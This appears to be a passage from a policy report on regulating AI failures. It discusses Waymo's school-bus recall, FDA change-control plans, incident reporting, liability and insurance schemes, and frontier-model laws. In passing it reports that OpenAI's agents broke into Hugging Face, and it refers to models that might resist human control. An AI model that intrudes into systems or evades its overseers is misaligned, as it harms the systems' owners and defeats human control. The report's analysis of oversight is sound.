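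| US rules for makers of medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | Included |

The AI Act also requires the provider to investigate the incident. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This matters for software because an update can erase the faulty version. But the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the delayed rules for those systems start to apply in late 2027.

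The medical rule is the best of the three for rare failures, because a company must report a dangerous malfunction even if the patient was unharmed. But someone has to judge what would probably happen if the malfunction happened again, and a company has an interest in judging leniently.

### Tracing events to a cause

Investigators next have to work out whether separate events share a cause. Waymo gave its explanation in the recall report it filed with NHTSA. Its cars already had a long-standing feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software version dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

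The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, and a tester who checked only whether the new predictions were more accurate might have approved them. Developers try to catch such faults with *regression tests*, which run every new version through a library of old situations. Even a test that included a school bus could have missed this fault if it ended as soon as the car stopped.

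Waymo attributed 12 police citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district alone had counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and Atlanta's had counted six illegal passings. Differences in record-keeping may explain the gap. But some cars may have passed buses for other reasons, which a repair aimed at this fault would not have fixed.

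### A repair before the recall

Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix without waiting for its next regular update. It installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event it knew of. That is fast for the car industry, where a recall often depends on owners bringing their cars to a garage. Waymo owns its fleet, so it could be sure of reaching all 3,067 affected vehicles.

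On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to file one, and the company did so on 10 December, after it had finished installing the fix. The filing was still useful because it put the defect and the remedy on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific claim to check.

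A recall doesn't protect anyone while engineers are still looking for the cause. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, according to CBS News. Over eight hours a day is a lot of service to give up, and some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. But Waymo could have offered a narrower limit, such as keeping its cars away from known bus stops when buses use them. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who believed the November software had made the cars "better than human drivers" around school buses, but his statement included no figures for the cars or for human drivers.

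### Whether the repair worked

In a letter dated 20 November and quoted by Government Technology, the district complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". The repair had been complete for only three days, which was too early to tell, but the violations did continue. The 20th Austin citation came on 1 December, and Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January. At least one of the later incidents followed a remote worker's wrong answer, which better predictions would not have prevented.

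On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026".

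NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents came after the repair is compatible with a large improvement. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and much more time has passed since. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cars passed 20 buses in the eight school weeks before the repair and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the repair, yet the weekly rate fell by about two-thirds. Even that would be a poor result for a repair that was supposed to remove the fault. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is not public, so nobody outside the inquiry can do this calculation with the real numbers.

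Luck could hardly explain the absence of citations that Waymo claims for April to early November. Austin recorded about four incidents in roughly six school weeks between the start of December and late January. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November would have brought about 13 more in Austin alone. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and someone who decides to issue it, so the claim doesn't show that Waymo's cars have stopped passing buses. It also doesn't show whether the November repair or some later change was responsible.

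### Why repairs to learned systems are hard to check

Engineers have to judge a fix to a learned system by how the system behaves. They either change numbers that have no individual meaning or add a rule that interacts with those numbers, so an inspector can't check the fix by looking at it, as they could with a new brake hose.

The obvious way to test a software update is to replay the events that went wrong. If the new software handled all 12 cited events correctly, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails in no more than about 22% of similar events. Engineers can also simulate thousands of variations, with different buses, streets and children. But they will tend to vary the details they already believe caused the failure, so the test is weakest when their diagnosis is wrong.

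Gathering evidence from the road takes time. In another invented example, suppose the faulty software drove past one stopped school bus in 500. Showing that the new version does so at most one-tenth as often would take about 15,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week would need 15 weeks. If the company updated its software every month, it would have released three newer versions by then.

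A regulator therefore needs to know which version was running at each incident and how many chances to fail each version had. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to list the software version involved in every incident, the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus, and every relevant change since March 2020, including any planned for the next 120 days. It also asked for video and for records of any help from remote workers. NHTSA asked the right questions, but not until December, more than two months after the Atlanta incident.

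Governments can also control updates before companies release them. United Nations Regulation 156, which applies in Europe and Japan among other places, requires a carmaker to run an audited system for managing updates and to keep a record of software versions. If an update affects something the authorities approved, the carmaker has to consult them again. In the United States, NHTSA does not approve a car's software before release, so it would not normally have examined Waymo's August update beforehand. A rule requiring such approval should exempt urgent repairs, like Waymo's in November, but make the company send its test results to the regulator within days.

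### Medical software that changes after clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way of approving changes in advance. Most medical AI reaches the American market through *510(k) clearance*, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This often doesn't require a clinical trial. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new clearance, which can take months.

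Since December 2022 American law has let makers of medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device. Under the agency's guidance, the maker should describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the risks. For example, a company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of the strokes in a separate set of 1,000 scans, and to do no worse than the old version for any age group. The company could then release any version that passed without further FDA review. Using the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

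Such plans let a developer improve its product quickly while the regulator still sets the test, and they require the developer to choose the pass mark before it knows the result. But a plan protects patients only from failures that its tests can detect. If a rare kind of stroke appears in one scan out of 5,000, a test set of 1,000 scans will probably not include one, so a new version could lose the ability to recognise it and still pass. Waymo's August update might also have passed every test in such a plan, unless one of the tests included a car waiting a long time for a school bus.

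The evidence behind the original clearances is often limited. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. About 56% reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated that none had been done. Only about 2% of the devices with a study had been tested in a randomised trial. Makers may have done work that the summaries omit, and a tool that measures an organ on a scan may not need a trial. But if a regulator knows little about how well the first version works, it has a weak baseline for judging the next one.

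Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. This suggests that better testing before sale would have caught some of the faults, although devices without reported validation may also differ in other ways.

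The 6% recall rate is a poor measure of how safe the other devices are. If few hospitals use a device, the conditions that expose its fault may never arise. Doctors may also fail to recognise a fault. If both the software and the radiologist miss a small tumour, the case looks like ordinary human error, and nobody sends the FDA a malfunction report. In 2025, Babic and colleagues examined the agency's reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing their safety. To find failures that doctors also miss, a hospital has to check the software's answers against what later happened to the patients.

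### A reporting system for all AI

Agencies collect incident reports on cars and medical devices, but many other AI systems have no such agency. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) compares 11 existing reporting systems and proposes one for AI. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, including safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users, and companies that build on a developer's model, could voluntarily report less severe events. Existing agencies would handle reports in their own fields, so reports of medical device failures would go to the FDA. Regulators would regularly review the list of reportable events and widen it as they learned more.

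The proposal starts narrow because too many reports can hide the important ones. The FDA receives over two million medical device reports a year. But a narrow list of severe events would have missed the school-bus incidents, as NHTSA's order did, so the voluntary channel matters more than it may seem to. In Waymo's case, the evidence that led to the inquiry came from a television station, and much of the later evidence came from cameras on school buses, whose owners had no interest in protecting the company.

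Voluntary reporting systems miss most incidents. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects from medicines went unreported. A regulator could still see whether a problem was growing if the share of incidents reported stayed constant, but publicity changes it. After a recall makes the news, people look for the fault, and reports can rise even as the fault becomes rarer.

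Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports mean little without a base rate. The 26 violations counted in Austin and Atlanta by early December amount to about 0.9 per million miles, since Waymo's cars had driven roughly 30 million miles since the school year began. An annual survey of American school-bus drivers implies roughly 40 million illegal passings a year, or about 12 per million miles that Americans drive. Waymo's cars may therefore pass stopped buses less often than human drivers do, as Peña claimed. The comparison is very rough, because it includes violations in only two districts but Waymo's miles everywhere, and because violations should be measured per stopped bus encountered, not per mile. If NHTSA routinely collected the number of stopped buses encountered, the comparison would not depend on guesswork.

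Fear of blame also keeps people silent, and the best-known remedy comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where pilots can report such mistakes. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly. The protection does not cover accidents or deliberate violations.

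Gailmard and colleagues suggest similarly protecting AI companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly and have not been wilfully negligent. The analogy with pilots is weaker than it looks. A pilot is often the only source of information about a mistake and would gain little from repeating it, while a company has records that an agency can demand and may profit from keeping a faulty product in service. A better rule would protect a company from punishment for reporting a fault, but not for failing to correct it afterwards. Individual engineers and remote workers need stronger protection because their position is much like the pilot's.

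### When the first failure is a disaster

A process that waits for an incident before triggering a recall or software update can't prevent the first incident. If that incident disables a national power grid or kills thousands of people, investigators may learn exactly what went wrong, but too late to prevent the harm.

Minor incidents can warn of disasters, but the warnings do not always reach the people who need them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and switched off the emergency cooling. The reactor was undamaged because it was running at 9% of full power and the operators found the mistake in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his employer to warn other plants, but it did not. Eighteen months later the same sequence began at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was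 close to full power, and about half the core melted.

Davis-Besse supports the reply, but people remember it because a disaster followed. Before a disaster, the report that warns of it is one among thousands that led to nothing. People also misread near misses. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who learned of a near miss made riskier decisions than people who had not, apparently because they took the good outcome as a sign of safety.

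The American nuclear regulator deals with both problems by scoring events. Its analysts calculate the chance that what failed in an event would have led to reactor core damage. If that chance is above one in a million, they classify the event as a precursor to an accident and study it further. A road regulator could do the same with school buses. If each illegal passing had a one-in-500 chance of killing a child, the 26 illegal passings in Austin and Atlanta would amount to about 0.05 expected deaths, even though nobody was hurt. The regulator could then compare them with actual crashes. For a new kind of AI system, the probabilities would be much less certain, because engineers have no tested model of how a small failure becomes a large one.

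Whether near misses can give warning of a disaster depends on how the safeguards fail. Suppose a plant has 10,000 dangerous moments a year and three safeguards, each of which fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together about once a century. Exactly two fail together about three times a year, so the regulator can expect about 300 near misses for each disaster, which is enough to learn from.

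A common-cause failure, such as a flaw in software that all three safeguards share, could also disable them together. If this happened at one dangerous moment in 100,000, it would add a disaster about every ten years. The near misses would still occur three times a year, but they would come from separate faults, and engineers could remove all of those faults without fixing the flaw that causes most of the disasters.

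The reply to the objection therefore holds for disasters that develop in stages and can stop partway. Some failures of frontier models may be like this, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did far less harm than they could have. But a single flaw that defeats every safeguard at once may produce no near misses, so a regulator who receives no reports of it learns almost nothing about how likely it is.

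## Liability and compulsory insurance

Recalls and software updates can fix a faulty system, but they don't compensate the people it has injured. Liability law makes whoever is responsible pay, which also gives companies a reason to prevent injuries. Suppose a better sensor would cost a robotaxi company $3 million a year but prevent injuries that would cost the company $5 million a year in compensation. Fitting the sensor would save the company $2 million a year. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes should make every safety improvement that costs less than the harm it prevents.

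Drivers seem to respond to liability. In 2004 the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that no-fault laws, which limit injured people's right to sue the driver who hit them, had increased traffic deaths in American states. Companies should respond at least as strongly if victims can prove their claims and the company can afford to pay.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a robotaxi enters a closed lane and injures a road worker. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, describe three legal rules under which she might claim:

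| Rule | What she must prove, besides her injury | Why a neural network makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the crash | She must show that a missing precaution would have kept the car out of the lane |
| Product liability | The car was defective, and the defect caused the crash | There may be no faulty line of code to point to |
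| Strict liability | The car's driving caused her injury | It usually doesn't, unless the cause of the injury is in dispute |

American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which create large risks even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil gives the example of blasting with dynamite and argues for treating frontier AI development much the same way.

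In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence instead. He thinks worries about opaque systems are probably overblown for self-driving cars, because a court can examine a company's policies, release decisions and accident rates without explaining its neural network, just as courts already judge whether people were careless without explaining their brains.

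That works well for deciding whether the company was careful, but it helps less with causation. Suppose the company skipped its tests on night-time lane closures, and the crash happened at night. The worker must still show that the tests would probably have revealed the fault. Ramakrishnan suggests letting a jury infer negligence whenever a system clearly malfunctions, which would help someone hit by a car that drove through cones. It would be less help to a patient whose tumour the software missed if many doctors would have missed it too.

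### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes product liability claims easier to prove. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless they are later substantially modified, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim still has to prove the defect, but the court must presume one if:

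- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It also remains liable for faults that its own updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. So if an update made its cars pass school buses, a company in Waymo's position couldn't avoid liability by showing that the cars were sound when they entered service.

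The directive is much weaker against catastrophes. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, and this defence is especially likely to apply to an unfamiliar failure mode. Only people can claim compensation under the directive, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work. If faulty software shut down a power grid, factories would have to claim for their losses under other laws. Governments may set up compensation schemes for victims of a bankrupt company, but the directive doesn't require them to.

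A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI. The European Commission formally withdrew it in July 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the American think tank CSIS. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

In the United States, states mostly set liability law, and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used the company's chatbots. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company had rushed a model to market over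 its safety researchers' objections. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The plaintiffs could argue that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, so the jury didn't need to know how each part of the network worked.

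AB 316, a 2025 California law, prevents defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate the same year, would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers under federal law.

### Harm larger than the company

Making liability claims easier does little to prevent a disaster that would cost more than a company owns. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the company can lose only its $20 billion, so its expected payment is $20 million a year. Halving the chance of disaster would be worth $100 million a year to society but only $10 million to the company. Halving the size of the disaster would save the company nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

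Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here, because a careful company may escape liability altogether. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm, and it can choose between three safety programmes:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected payment if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
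| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic one, which costs it $60 million including the expected payment. Under negligence, the developer would choose the advanced programme if the court accepted it as reasonable care, because it could then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if the court demanded the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer would do better to choose the basic one for $60 million and risk bankruptcy. Negligence can therefore improve the result in this example, but it can't get the developer to choose the comprehensive programme.

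Liability can also discourage a company from looking for dangers, since its own test results may become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate risks or hire independent evaluators. A company might be unable to pay after a catastrophe, so he would also consider making its directors personally liable. He concludes that even with these changes, regulators need powers to act before harm occurs.

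### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of harm too large for the company to pay for.

In the example of the $20 billion company, the unpaid part of the expected harm is $180 million a year. If the company causes a related minor accident once every ten years on average, punitive damages of $1.8 billion each time would cover it. If minor accidents are rarer, the damages have to be larger, but the company can't pay more than it owns. The scheme can cover all of the unpaid harm only if minor accidents are at least nine times as common as the disaster.

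A company might also find a cheap way to prevent the minor accidents that does nothing to prevent the disaster. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would therefore make punitive damages depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm also reduces the large risk. He also accepts that liability is unlikely to sufficiently deter disasters that produce no near misses, which would include a common-cause failure that disables every safeguard at once.

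Courts would find it difficult to calculate punitive damages even in a promising case. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage was small compared with what such agents might do elsewhere. A court would have to estimate the chance that a similar break-in would cause a disaster, and nobody has a tested model for that. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Punitive damages of $1.8 billion for an accident that did $1 million of harm would be 1,800 times the compensation.

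### Making companies insure

A government could instead require the company to insure the $180 billion that it can't pay. A premium that exactly matched the risk would be $180 million a year. If the company halved the chance of disaster, its premium would fall by $90 million and its own expected payment by $10 million, so it would gain the full $100 million that the improvement is worth to society.

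This works only if the insurer notices the improvement and cuts the premium. Otherwise the company gains just $10 million, as it would without insurance. If the policy also covered the first $20 billion at a fixed premium, the company would gain nothing. Economists call this weakening of incentives *moral hazard*. The insurer can limit it by inspecting the company or making it pay part of any loss.

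Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. If nobody can sue a company, its insurer has no claims to pay and little reason to inspect its systems. The comments criticise a California working group's draft report on frontier AI, which suggested that insurance alone could make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause.

The larger difficulty is finding $180 billion in coverage. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI has at most $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, less than 0.2% of the amount needed.

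### The American nuclear pool

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, American reactor operators now have two layers of cover. The first is $500 million of private insurance for each site, which operators buy from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must pay up to about $158 million per reactor. The scheme includes 95 reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts this second layer at about $15 billion and the total available at more than $16 billion.

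Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. The pool could easily run out. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, roughly four times the American limit.

The second layer does little to punish the operator that causes an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the charge is the same for every reactor, so an operator with one reactor would pay about 1% of the second layer whether or not the accident was at its plant. The operator that had the accident would also lose an expensive reactor, which is a strong incentive to prevent accidents. But the shared charge mainly gives the other operators a reason to watch that operator.

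*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for frontier AI. Only developers would be liable for specified catastrophic events. They would be strictly liable, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to insure that liability. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers do. He also describes a case in which a company ignored warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's own safety body. INPO sent the warnings to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

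This is weaker evidence for insurance than it looks. Operators set up INPO only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the insurance scheme was already 22 years old. A government regulator also licenses and inspects every American reactor, so nobody can say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurers.

AI also differs from nuclear power. CSIS points out that reactors are few, stay in known places and have a single regulator, while a defect in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. Trout partly addresses this by focusing on specified catastrophic events, so a court wouldn't have to trace every minor error. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share a pool. If six developers split a $15 billion pool equally, each would owe $2.5 billion, which the largest could probably afford. A $200 billion pool would require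 about $33 billion from each, and they might owe it just after the disaster had made their own models unsaleable.

Making only the developer liable also gives companies that use its model less reason to be careful. A power company might connect a model to its grid without a backup, even if it were the only one able to install one. Trout's scheme makes most sense for a disaster that starts inside a developer's own systems, where nobody else could have prevented it.

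Governments can cover losses above what a pool can pay, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002. CSIS recommends preparing a similar backstop for AI. The government should charge developers for it according to their risk, or taxpayers would be subsidising the most dangerous ones. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors would set money aside in advance, so it would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. They would receive regular payments from the developer but lose their money if a defined disaster occurred.

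### What insurers do now

CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover over an accusation alone. An insurer that files may not use the exclusion. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to.

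A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re's policy pays when a system's measured performance falls below an agreed level, which suits frequent errors that both sides can count. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover for failures such as false answers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. These policies may help a business whose chatbot gives bad advice, but they are far too small to cover a catastrophe.

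Insurers normally set prices from past claims. For a disaster that has never happened, they have to estimate the risk from engineering models and inspections, and their estimates can easily differ. If one insurer puts the yearly chance of a $180 billion payout at one in 1,000 and another at one in 10,000, their basic premiums are $180 million and $18 million. The developer will choose the cheaper insurer. Even if the higher estimate is right, that insurer has a 95% chance of going 50 years without a claim, so its price would probably seem right for decades.

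*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. A single insurer would avoid this contest, but it would have no competitor to expose a careless estimate. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. (He now works for AIUC, which he says didn't fund the research.) Even an inaccurate premium could be useful, as long as it fell when a developer added safeguards that worked.

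Insurers have improved safety in some industries. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Insurers' record on computer security is more disputed. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses that record to argue against relying on insurers. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements, and may have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

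Both accounts can be true, because an insurer can check fairly easily whether a customer uses multi-factor authentication, but checking whether a frontier model would resist human control is much harder. An insurer with only a few very large customers could inspect each one closely, but it would need the same access and expertise as a regulator reviewing a safety case.

### When the safer system pays more

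Liability can slow the adoption of a system that is safer overall if users of the older alternative pay for less of the harm they cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers cause $100 million of harm over some distance but pay only $30 million, because many of them have little insurance and few assets. Robotaxis cause $40 million of harm over the same distance, and their operators pay all of it. Robotaxis do 60% less harm, but their liability costs are a third higher. If fares reflect those costs, some passengers will stay with human drivers.

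California requires self-driving car companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, but ordinary drivers need only $30,000 of insurance for each person they injure. Reducing these companies' liability would narrow this gap, but their victims would receive less compensation. Requiring human drivers to carry more insurance would be better, although it would make driving more expensive for people who can least afford it.

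A doctor who follows customary practice is often safe from a negligence claim, even if software would have caught the disease. But courts don't always accept custom as a defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. Working without an established AI system could eventually be negligent too.

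For some older risks, such as whooping cough, victims usually can't sue anyone, but a child injured by the vaccine might be able to sue its maker. In the 1980s several makers of childhood vaccines left the American market after a wave of lawsuits. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault fund, which pays for recognised vaccine injuries from a tax on each dose. The fund kept vaccines available and spared families from proving negligence. But the tax is the same however safe a manufacturer's vaccine is, so the fund relies on the FDA to keep vaccines safe. A similar fund for robotaxis could charge each company according to its own crash record, which would preserve the incentive to prevent ordinary crashes, but the charge would not reflect the risk of a fleet-wide disaster that had not yet happened.

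## Rules for general-purpose AI models

A robotaxi does one job, so a regulator can compare it with human drivers. A *general-purpose model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, may write software, suggest diagnoses and operate a computer, and other companies build it into products that its developer never tests. The European Union and three American states now have laws for developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models. These laws mainly require developers to explain how they manage the risk of catastrophe, and mostly let them decide how much risk to accept.

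### Why the usual methods fit badly

A general-purpose model has no fixed operating domain. Its developer can't list every task that millions of people will give it, whereas Waymo can list the roads its cars use, which lets a regulator exclude the dangerous ones.

Some of those people also want to cause harm. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries once has a 1% chance of getting through, but someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. The company can close the account, though the person may open another.

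A robotaxi that drives better is usually safer, but a more skilled general-purpose model may not be. A model that gets better at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems.

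For misuse, the relevant comparison is between what people can do with the model and what they could do without it, a difference researchers call *uplift*. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year attempt a biological attack, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100,000 people. Expected deaths are 100 a year. If a model raises each person's chance to one in 100,000, expected deaths rise to 1,000, so the model would have to save 900 lives a year elsewhere to offset the increase. A very useful model might do that, but nobody can measure the added deaths or the lives saved well enough to apply a rule like positive risk balance.

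### Where models outperform people

In OpenAI's GDPval test (2025), professionals from 44 occupations blindly compared work by AI models with work by human experts. They judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. So these models are often a good alternative to a professional for short, well-defined office tasks, especially as they are faster and cheaper. But the percentages don't show how serious the failures are. Reviewers classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, including wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

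The choice of human baseline matters as much here as it does for cars. In June 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a system built around OpenAI's o3 model correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors weren't allowed to consult colleagues or look anything up, so the gap in an ordinary hospital would probably be much smaller.

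An AI model that scores highly on a dangerous subject may not give people much practical help with it. Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025) asked virologists and AI models about practical laboratory problems. The o3 model scored 43.8%, while experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found no significant benefit from AI models in a randomised trial of 153 beginners doing laboratory work. Only 5.2% of those with AI models finished the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and newer models may help more, but it still gives regulators a reason not to treat exam scores as a measure of danger.

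### Which developers the laws cover

Since lawmakers can't easily measure how dangerous a model is, they use the computing power used to train it as a rough substitute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same figure.

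Most duties in these states fall only on developers whose revenue, including affiliated companies' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This exempts small companies, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that trains a very capable model and sells nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, proposes regulating large developers as businesses, as governments do with banks and insurers, because rules tied to a model's features soon go out of date. A threshold based on research spending would cover the laboratory with no sales.

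The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough. A May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, found three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Mythos, whose release had alarmed the White House, was not among the three. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so the count may be too low. CSIS infers that the California law would cover only xAI and OpenAI in practice, but Anthropic published a framework to comply with it in December 2025.

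The threshold will also get less useful as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about an eighth as many in two years, which is below the American threshold. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can make them.

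### What counts as a catastrophe

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
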